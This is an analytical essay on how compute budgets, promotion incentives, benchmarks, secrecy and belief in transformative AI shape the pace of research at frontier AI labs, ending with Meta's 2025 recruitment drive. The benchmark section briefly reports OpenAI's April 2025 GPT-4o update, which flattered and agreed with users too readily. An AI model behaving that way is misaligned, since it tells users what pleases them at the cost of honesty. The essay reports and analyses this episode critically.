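| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
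| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $9 billion | about 50% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

In 2024, about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending went on experiments and other development work, 7% on final runs and 26% on serving customers. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's own projections. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, and without that model the share is about 12%. All of these are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

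The estimate for OpenAI also suggests why Whitfill and Wu's one-to-three ratio of research to training compute was too low. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" in 2024, but final runs cost only about $500 million, so most of that money must also have paid for development work.

### Customers and researchers compete for chips

OpenAI's spending on computing for customers grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2025, while its R&D compute spending grew by about 80%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports an even split between the two in 2025. If OpenAI had divided its 2025 spending as it did in 2024, research would have had about $13 billion instead of $9 billion. However, it probably could not have afforded the same total, because customers supplied much of the money and their growing numbers helped attract the investors who supplied the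 rest.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, praised the company in *Joining OpenAI at 10* for staying "anchored" to research. The spending figures are better evidence, and they are mixed, because research received much more computing power even as its share of the total fell.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview from May 2026, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that the company won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this makes customers harder to serve. He also said Anthropic could bring in billions of dollars more by selling the capacity its own employees use. Rao did not say how high the minimum is, and a low one might never affect a decision.

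Researchers can use more of a lab's chips when customer demand is low. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, a source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026). If customers need 80% of a lab's chips for half the day and 40% for the other half, researchers can use an average of 40%. They would have only 20% if the lab reserved enough chips for peak demand around the clock. But a lab may be unable to reassign chips to research if its cloud partners use them to serve its models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out.

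Demand can also change what a lab trains. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 partly because a larger one would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure to release something. OpenAI's total spending on experiments probably still rose. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of an interview with Greg Brockman, reports that a shortage of computing power later forced the company to cut its top priorities to two: a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems at work. OpenAI moved computing power from its video generator, Sora, to reasoning models. This hurt people who wanted better video models but may have sped up work on the company's most capable models.

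Products also take up researchers' time. OpenAI built the first version of Codex, its coding agent, in seven weeks in 2025, with a team that French-Owen remembers as about eight engineers, four researchers and five others. The researchers' share comes to 28 weeks of work, or about half a year for one person. That was little time to spend on a tool that OpenAI's researchers now use heavily. A shopping feature that took as much of their time would have helped research only by bringing in money.

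### Promotion and credit

French-Owen writes that OpenAI mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that people who were poor at speaking or office politics could still rise. Chen said that research managers are often the people who did the best research. Such managers are better able to recognise a good idea before it has produced a result. They may also favour ideas like their own, and Chen admitted that managers judge new researchers partly by whether their intuitions match the managers' own.

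Promotion that depends on launches gives researchers a reason to avoid slow work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher can either make an existing model cheaper to run, which takes eight months and has a 90% chance of success, or try a new way of training, which takes three years and has a 20% chance. If success with the new method would be worth 100 times as much to the lab, trying it is worth about 22 times as much on average. But a researcher who comes up for promotion after a year will probably have a launch to report if they chose the cheaper model, and can't have one if they chose the new method.

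Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, described this problem in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). He had spent much of his time fixing and testing an old system. The promotion committee turned him down because he could not show how much his work had helped the company, so he began choosing projects that would look good to it. This is one disappointed employee's account of ordinary software work, and Google has since changed its review system.

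Frontier labs may have a milder form of the same problem. Chen said it usually takes six months to a year to see which new researchers will have the most impact, but most slow projects take longer than that. Managers can avoid penalising researchers on slow projects by judging the quality of their work along the way. Chen seems to want this, as he described valuable colleagues who have a huge number of ideas, many of them bad, and who come up with a phenomenal one just as others begin to doubt them.

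Outsiders can rarely tell who deserves credit for a model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors. Researchers who want a promotion or a job offer from a rival lab therefore depend on what colleagues say about them, which gives them a reason to work on prominent projects even when they would contribute little.

### Benchmarks as targets

A good benchmark can speed up research by settling arguments about which idea works. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest to about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry, and most of the field soon changed direction. But a team that can earn chips or praise with a higher score may learn to raise the score without improving the model, as the multitask model of pay predicts. Chen said OpenAI's staff call this "benchmaxing". One way is to train a model heavily on questions that resemble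 the test.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, tried to avoid fixed questions. Visitors write a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site then turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, so that a lead of *d* points gives a model a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

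*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

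Part of such a gain is luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. If that gap is typical, random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 15 points, and the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would gain about 23 points by chance. The rest of the 100 points must come from differences in how much visitors like the versions. A company that picks the most popular version gets a model that visitors like more, but not necessarily one that is better at difficult work.

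Labs could also train on data from Chatbot Arena. In another experiment, the researchers increased the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with no matching improvement on a general knowledge test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

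*The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors who worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed the analysis and said that any developer could test models privately. But Meta advertised the score of an "experimental" version of Llama 4, which ranked second. The version it released was later ranked 32nd.

Tuning a finished model for a leaderboard probably takes little research time. A bad measure does more damage when managers use it to decide which methods to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its tests and user trials had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. The company trusted the numbers and had to withdraw the update within days.

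OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by having separate teams write the tests and improve the models. The test writers then succeed by finding what a model can't do. Rao said Anthropic relies mainly on what customers report, since the best models score near the maximum on many public tests. Customer reports are harder to game than tests, but they favour improvements customers can use now.

### Room for failure and the size of teams

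OpenAI holds reviews every month or two, whereas the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists for five years. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Hughes scientists with 393 similar biologists, and the five-year appointments seemed to help the Hughes scientists write more highly cited papers. The institute also continued funding for about two years after deciding not to renew an appointment, so failure did not immediately close a laboratory.

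Frequent reviews need not discourage risky work if researchers can lose a project's chips without damaging their careers. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, some participants were paid only for later profits, so they lost nothing by failing early. About 80% of them had found the best location by the final round, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits throughout. Chen says OpenAI gets useful write-ups from risky projects that fail, but an outsider can't judge how well the company tolerates failure without knowing what happened to the people who wrote them.

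Team size may matter too. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They measured disruption by whether later work cites a paper without also citing the earlier papers it built on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, *b* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. If *a* is 60, *b* is 20 and *c* is 20, D is 0.4. As teams grew from one person to 50, the typical paper fell by about 70 percentile points on this measure, patents by 30 and software by 50.

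The pattern also held when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so unconventional people's preference for working alone doesn't fully explain it. But people may form large teams when a problem calls for steady development, and a paper with a long list of sources will tend to score lower regardless of the quality of its ideas. The study therefore doesn't justify training a frontier model with five people. It is consistent with the arrangement French-Owen describes, in which a few people start a project and others join if it goes well.

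Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of patient industrial research. A small group there invented the transistor in 1947, inside an organisation of thousands. AT&T's monopoly gave it a steady income, and its researchers had little reason to fear that a rival telephone company would beat them to a discovery. Frontier AI labs have more money but much less time. The transistor research also had a practical purpose, because AT&T needed something better than vacuum tubes for its network.

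### Merging Google Brain and DeepMind

Google went from spreading its computing power widely to concentrating it. David Luan was about the 30th person OpenAI hired and later helped to lead Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, according to Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He has argued that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, whereas at Google everyone had a quota of computing power. If 20 teams shared 1,000 chips equally, for example, each would have 50, and none could train a large language model that needed 500, even though the company had enough chips to train two.

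Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said he would "somewhat agree" with this account when Latent Space asked him about it in February 2026. Google Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind had been training large models separately. Dean wrote a one-page memo calling this stupid because it divided the chips and the best people. Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined group released its first Gemini model that December.

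Concentrating computing power helped Google build one large model, but the transformer came out of the older quota system. Eight researchers published it in 2017, before Google had decided that its future depended on language models. A quota system lets people try ideas their leaders don't believe in, but it is bad at scaling up the ones that work. Google's experience supports both points, though Dean has an interest in tracing the change to his own memo.

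Arguments over chips continued after the merger because Google also sells computing power to other companies. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimated that Anthropic would directly buy more than 20% of the AI chips Google ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. They blamed Google DeepMind's troubles on these sales and on a slow, timid culture, and put its chance of leading again at zero. Less than three months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Google evidently still had enough chips to compete, though the sales may have done some harm.

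Google tightened control again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. One person can now move staff and chips between research and the product. Gemini 4 was already well under way, so its success in October is weak evidence about the new arrangement. Fortune (2026) connects the earlier merger with a return to a "shipping culture", and reports that the co-founder Sergey Brin called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. Nobody has published evidence that longer hours sped up Google's research.

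### Publication and secrecy

Labs published much more before their research became so valuable. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing competition and safety. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that Google had begun to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. DeepMind later delayed some papers by six months, and a researcher there told the Financial Times that it was hard to imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now. At OpenAI, French-Owen could not tell outsiders the details of his work, and several internal messaging workspaces had their own access rules.

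Secrecy should help a leading lab because most of its R&D compute goes on finding out what works. A rival that already knew could skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax, which spent 22.6% on final runs, fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai also trails the leading labs, but its share is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive.

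Studies of other industries suggest that restricting access to discoveries slows everyone else. In 1956 a legal settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents, including those of Bell Labs, free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that inventions building on those patents increased by 17%, mainly at young and small companies. There was no such increase in telecommunications, where AT&T kept its monopoly. Heidi Williams (2013) studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and protected for up to two years. These genes led to 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development than comparable genes in the public domain.

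Both studies concern knowledge that people could read about but not freely use. Secret training methods are harder to build on because outsiders may not know they exist, but employees can also take them to a new job more easily. Neither study measures whether AT&T or Celera would have done less research if they had expected to share the results.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested that trade-off in *Open Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015). Several hundred programmers competed to write software for a problem in computational biology. Some could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while others had to keep theirs secret until the end. Those in the open contest made less effort but got better results, because they could improve on the best existing solution. They also tried fewer approaches. This suggests that openness speeds up work on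 an idea that already looks good, while secrecy leads people to explore more alternatives.

Frontier labs keep their results from each other, so they repeat experiments. They may still pursue similar ideas, because they recruit from the same few companies and watch the same rivals. Central direction makes this worse, since a lab that concentrates on a dozen projects has fewer resources left for ideas nobody else is trying. The effect on the field is probably smaller than in Celera's case, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others still release models and describe many of their methods.

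A lab can gain from keeping a discovery secret only if it can use the discovery itself. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the transformer, in June 2018, a year after Google published the design. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI would have had to discover it independently or hire someone who knew it, but Google's own researchers would still have been limited by their computing quotas.

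## How belief in transformative AI affects who joins and what labs attempt

A manager who gives most of a lab's chips to one idea rarely has proof that it will work. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI organised their labs around building general AI, though they could not show when they began that it was possible or that anyone would pay for it. Those early years are the best evidence that a stated aim can change what researchers attempt, because the financial incentive to pursue general AI was much weaker then.

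### Betting on general AI before it paid

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence". Most AI researchers then avoided talking about general AI because it sounded unserious. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. DeepMind had no product to sell at that point. Google bought the company in 2014 and covered its losses for years, including about £477 million in 2019.

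When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019, after OpenAI had started taking investors' money, Sam Altman told an audience, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." He added that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return. Greg Brockman's journal shows that at least one founder was also thinking about his own fortune, but people who only wanted to get rich had safer options.

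Belief in transformative AI mattered most in the decision to train much larger language models. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that each tenfold increase in training compute reduced a measure of how badly a model predicts text by only about 11%. A manager who needed a product within a year had little reason to pay for that. OpenAI's leaders thought these small, steady gains would add up to general abilities, and within months they had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

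Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published similar regularities in 2017, but Baidu did not go on to build anything like GPT-3. So the evidence alone was not enough to prompt the bet.

Commercial companies were building larger models too, though more slowly. Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion six months later. If the largest commercial models had kept doubling in size every six months, they would have reached GPT-3's size in about October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI. This estimate extrapolates from only two models and measures size rather than capability, but it suggests that OpenAI's conviction brought the result forward by a year or two rather than a decade. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers.

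It is less clear whether labs bet on scale because they aimed to build general AI or only because they believed scale would work. A software company with the same belief and no interest in general AI might have made the same bet. But the belief was most common among people who already wanted to build general AI, probably because they had spent years asking what it would require.

### What a shared mission saves

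OpenAI's aim also helped it hire. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, which summarises an account by the journalist Karen Hao, says that OpenAI recruited researchers by appealing to its mission instead of trying to outbid Google on salaries. Ilya Sutskever told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, though OpenAI had still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016.

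The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled this kind of hiring in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a worker's effort, e, is also the chance that a project succeeds, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth v to the employer and m to the worker, apart from any pay. The worker's motivation, m, is zero for someone who cares only about money. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

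The worker chooses e to make (b + m)e − e²/2 as large as possible, which gives

e = b + m

The employer knows this and chooses b to make (v − b)(b + m) as large as possible, which gives

b = (v − m)/2

Motivation therefore replaces some of the bonus, and effort rises to (v + m)/2. If the worker cares about success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.

These formulas apply when the worker has no good alternative. If another employer offers a job worth u to the worker, the first employer has to match it. If we leave out the model's small fixed wage, the bonus becomes √(2u) − m and effort becomes √(2u). The table uses v = 0.6, with u = 0.125 for the strong outside offer and m = 0.2 for the worker who shares the mission.

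| | Bonus | Effort | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outside offer, money only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Weak outside offer, shared mission | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Strong outside offer, money only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Strong outside offer, shared mission | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Frontier researchers have very strong outside offers, so the last two rows fit them better. In those rows, the mission cuts the cost of the same effort by 40% but doesn't raise effort, so it can speed up research only if the lab spends the saving on something useful, such as chips. Anthropic spends about three times as much on computing as on people. If its pay would be two thirds higher without a shared mission, the saving would cover roughly a fifth of its computing costs.

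The model may overstate the discount because it assumes the worker's alternative is an employer with no mission. A believer who can choose between two labs with the same mission gets m at either, so the labs have to compete on pay. Anthropic can probably pay a believer less than Meta would have to, but not less than another lab the believer trusts equally.

Besley and Ghatak also show that staff can work harder at organisations with smaller bonuses, because motivated workers don't need large ones. So if a low-paying lab did faster research than a high-paying one, the difference might only reflect who had joined each lab, and it would not show that money slows researchers down.

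The match can also go wrong after someone has been hired. If the employer and worker prefer different missions, the best choice in the model is often a compromise, because the worker then tries harder and needs a smaller bonus. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, describes a case without one. He joined Anthropic in late 2022 expecting to help set its strategy for beneficial uses of AI, but found that it had mostly decided to automate tasks such as customer support, to earn revenue and train bigger models. Within weeks he felt unmotivated. When he told his manager that he couldn't work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work more hours so that he could do those as well as his assigned work. Vendrov was in a junior role and wrote from memory, so his account is weak evidence of how common this was.

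### Scientists who accept lower pay

Scott Stern looked for a pay discount like this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He surveyed biologists with doctorates who had several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across different scientists would hide the discount, because the most able tend to get both more money and more freedom. Companies that let their researchers publish offered roughly a quarter less pay.

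The result concerns freedom to take part in science rather than a wish to transform the world, but it still bears on labs that publish less than they used to. A lab that forbids its researchers to publish may have to pay them more or offer something else they want. Axios reports that top AI researchers say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Large labs can supply computing power more easily than any university.

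A willingness to accept less pay does not show that someone does better research. In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) examined this question using surveys of 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates at American companies. In 2001, respondents rated how important various job features were to them on a scale from 1 to 4. In 2003, they reported how many patent applications had named them as inventors over the previous five years.

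People who scored one standard deviation higher on the desire for intellectual challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications. For the desire for salary, the difference was 15.9%. Neither the wish to contribute to society nor the wish for promotion had a significant effect. These estimates adjust for the other motives and for factors such as experience and field.

Adjusting for hours worked hardly changed the effects of the motives, even though people who worked about 59 hours a week had 87% more applications than those who worked 40. Sauermann and Cohen think motives probably affect which problems people choose and how they think about them.

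Some of the patents predate the first survey, so success may have shaped what people said they wanted. But the scientists' motives were fairly stable, and changes in them were unrelated to patents. On this evidence, fascination with the problem helps research more clearly than wanting to do good does, and wanting money helps nearly as much as fascination. These motives are easy to confuse at an AI lab. Vendrov recalls a lunch where someone said that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, and a teammate answered that some just found the technology "really cool".

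### What AI staff say and expect

There is little survey evidence on why people join frontier labs. A 2020 survey of 160 American AI professionals by Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page found that respondents were more willing to work on defence projects with humanitarian uses. This shows that a project's purpose can affect which work people accept, but it doesn't show how much pay they would give up for it.

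Anthropic has published better evidence on what its staff expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says that 1,334 employees took part, at least a quarter of the workforce. It also reports that, in Anthropic's economic model, their answers implied median American economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public's answers.

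Greater optimism alone does not explain the staff's views, because in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The survey cannot establish whether Anthropic attracts people with these expectations or whether working there produces them. Staff see new models early, and 59% said AI cut the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

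These expectations also make it harder to tell whether belief or money motivates a researcher. Suppose a researcher expects a lab's shares to be worth twice what the market thinks. They would value a $1 million share grant at $2 million, so they would not see turning down $1.5 million in cash elsewhere as a sacrifice. Refusing a rival's higher offer is therefore weaker evidence of devotion than it seems. Belief can also make cash more attractive. Axios reports that some researchers want to earn as much as possible now because they worry that AI will automate much of their work.

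### Whether large rewards drive out the mission

A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that most of the company's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months. If so, half of the staff joined when Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

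Large rewards could weaken a mission by changing the motivation of people already there or by changing who applies. Psychologists call the first effect crowding out. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent high-school students out to collect for charity. Pairs who received 1% of what they raised collected much less than pairs who received nothing. Pairs who received 10% collected more than those who received 1%, but no more than the unpaid pairs. However, students collecting for one afternoon differ greatly from researchers with million-dollar packages. Besley and Ghatak treat motivation as fixed, and Sauermann and Cohen had no suitable measure, so neither study can show whether crowding out occurs in skilled work.

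The evidence on how pay affects who applies is better, but mixed. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican government programme that randomly advertised some jobs at about a third more pay than others. The higher pay attracted more able applicants, who were no less motivated by public service. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno (2019) varied what advertisements said about the earnings of community health workers. The promise of higher earnings discouraged the most public-spirited candidates, apparently because it made the job look more commercial.

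The share of a lab's staff who believe in transformative AI can change a great deal without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 believers and 50 other people apply, and after interviews the lab hires 90% of the believers and 30% of the others. It hires 45 believers and 15 others, so 75% of its recruits are believers. If rising pay then increases the number of other applicants to 450 but attracts no more believers, the lab hires 45 believers and 135 others at the same rates, and the believers' share falls to 25%.

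Larger rewards also give applicants more reason to rehearse for interviews, which makes the interviews easier to pass. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article, repeats an online story, which may not be true, about an applicant who deleted posts supporting open-source AI, practised arguing that it was a security risk and got a job at Anthropic worth $1 million a year.

An Anthropic recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. Vendrov found it unclear whether his job offer depended on saying yes. If Anthropic could enforce such pledges, they would screen recruits better than any interview, because agreeing is a loss for someone who wants to spend the money but not for someone who would have donated it anyway.

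The share of staff who are believers matters more when people depend on one another's work. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model workers in pairs who succeed only if both make an effort. If believers would make that effort without a bonus and others wouldn't, random pairs would succeed 56% of the time when 75% of staff are believers, and 6% when 25% are. In the 25% case, the employer would have to start paying bonuses to everyone, including the believers.

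Anthropic already pays very well, so the newcomers have a strong incentive to work. If they resemble the scientists that Sauermann and Cohen surveyed, a lab of people who want money might invent almost as much as a lab of people who love the problem. Amodei's worry may then have more to do with loyalty and caution than with speed, because people who came for the shares have less reason to accept a delay that lowers the share price.

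Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture, according to Fortune. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes his essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". 新智元 reports that he refuses to raise pay to match rivals' offers, partly because he thinks doing so would damage the culture. These choices suggest he considers belief important to the company's success, although a chief executive who only wanted to keep staff cheaply might do the same.

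### Marketing or ideology

Some critics think the labs' missions are marketing. Altman wrote in 2013 that the most successful founders set out to create something like a religion, and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it, as Hao recounts in Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*. Warnings that AI could threaten civilisation also advertise its power, and may persuade a bank that a model can handle customer complaints.

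This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's founders talked about general AI when it hurt their reputation and they had no customers to impress. Later statements are harder to judge. One of Anthropic's directors suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, but Amodei rejected that style of marketing, according to Weinberg's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. Weinberg adds that Amodei's leadership has frustrated some investors. Yet the company was hugely successful commercially with its gloomier message, so he may have seen no need to change it.

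A lab's mission would still matter if its leaders were insincere about it, because they could use it to recruit people who believed it, and those people would then choose the experiments.

Other critics accept that the belief is sincere but object to its effects. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the race for general AI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to the history of eugenics. They argue that wealthy supporters of these ideas helped to fund the labs, and that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined use to test against. If they are right, belief greatly affected the direction of research, though they disagree with the founders about whether that was good.

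In "Gods and Demons", a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) argues that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both treat general AI as almost inevitable and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves. Elsewhere in the book, she argues that OpenAI's mission is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret it whenever they want more money, talent or control.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes the "goal lottery", one of six traps, in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that its merits don't justify. The paper's example is OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A lab with this aim would build nearly the same thing as a lab that wants to sell as much automated labour as possible. If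 investors' interests helped select this definition, the aim is not an independent cause of the lab's speed.

Critics of AGI as a research goal also argue that researchers use the term as though they agreed on its meaning when they don't, and that the promise of generality lets labs postpone deciding what a system is for. They would prefer several specific goals. Defenders can answer that narrow goals would probably not have produced GPT-3, since no single task justified its cost. They can also point out that a belief can be true even if it benefits the people who hold it. For example, funders had an interest in believing that scale would work, and models did improve with scale.

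The criticism applies more strongly to the labs of 2026 than to those of 2010. OpenAI wrote its economic definition two years after it started paying top researchers more than $1 million and a year after its founders began discussing a for-profit company. Legg made his forecast before either lab had anything comparable at stake.

### How fear of AI can speed up a lab

People who think AI is dangerous have helped build some of the most capable systems. Hao writes that work on scaling laws, on models that write code and on training with human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects. Training with human feedback teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. A technique meant to make models do what people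 want had also made them far more useful. Product teams would have wanted that too, and might have developed the technique a little later.

The fear also brought in people. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged readers to work at the leading labs and influence them from inside. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls a short summary of his team's early questions: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The purpose of such work is safety, but customers also prefer a model with good judgement.

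Anthropic's founders saw the fear of very powerful AI as a reason to work at the frontier. They reasoned that somebody would build it whether or not they took part, so it would be better if careful developers were among the leaders. A leading lab can study the most capable models, influence regulation and show rivals that a cautious lab can succeed. Staying in the lead takes billions of dollars, so the lab has to sell its models and keep improving them. As Hao describes it, Amodei thought development should go faster while adoption was held back.

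Each step in this argument is open to doubt. If several labs build transformative AI because they each believe somebody else will build it anyway, together they may make that belief true. Outsiders may also disagree about which lab is careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

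The essay *Two Anthropics* points out that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic's practices as it becomes a serious competitor for their customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but they faced similar pressure from regulators and may have written them anyway.

Whether a careful new lab reduces the risk of catastrophe can depend on how its rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each existing lab would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won the race, and the newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of winning and the other labs don't change their behaviour, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 24%, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, slightly above the original 20%. If they copy its precautions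 instead and their risk falls to 16%, the overall risk falls to 14.5%. People who agree that AI is dangerous can reach opposite conclusions about whether to join a lab, depending on how they expect its rivals to behave.

In his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman made a different safety argument for moving quickly. If researchers paused while chip factories kept working, unused computing power would pile up, and capability could jump when research resumed. People in AI safety call this a hardware overhang. Altman suggested that it might be safer to reach AGI sooner and have the change come gradually. The argument works only if faster research does not also lead to more chips. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, which would have added to the computing power that, by his argument, makes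 delay dangerous.

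## What happened when money and stated aims pointed different ways

Most of what a frontier lab does would please both its investors and the people who want transformative AI, so it is weak evidence of which group sets the pace. A few episodes between 2023 and 2026 are better evidence. In some, a lab had plenty of money but little shared belief, or strong belief and little commercial pressure. In others, staff or leaders had to choose between what they said they wanted and what paid. Several things changed at once in each episode, so none cleanly separates the effect of money from that of belief.

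### Meta's recruitment drive

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed developers. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers for the unit, sometimes taking homemade soup to their houses. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years, with much of the money available sooner than it would be from shares at other companies. Meta also compensated recruits for equity they gave up by leaving their employers. It hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models.

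Meta should have caught up quickly if pay determines the pace of research. But if shared belief matters more, the people who joined Meta for the money should have achieved less there than they had elsewhere, or left soon after joining.

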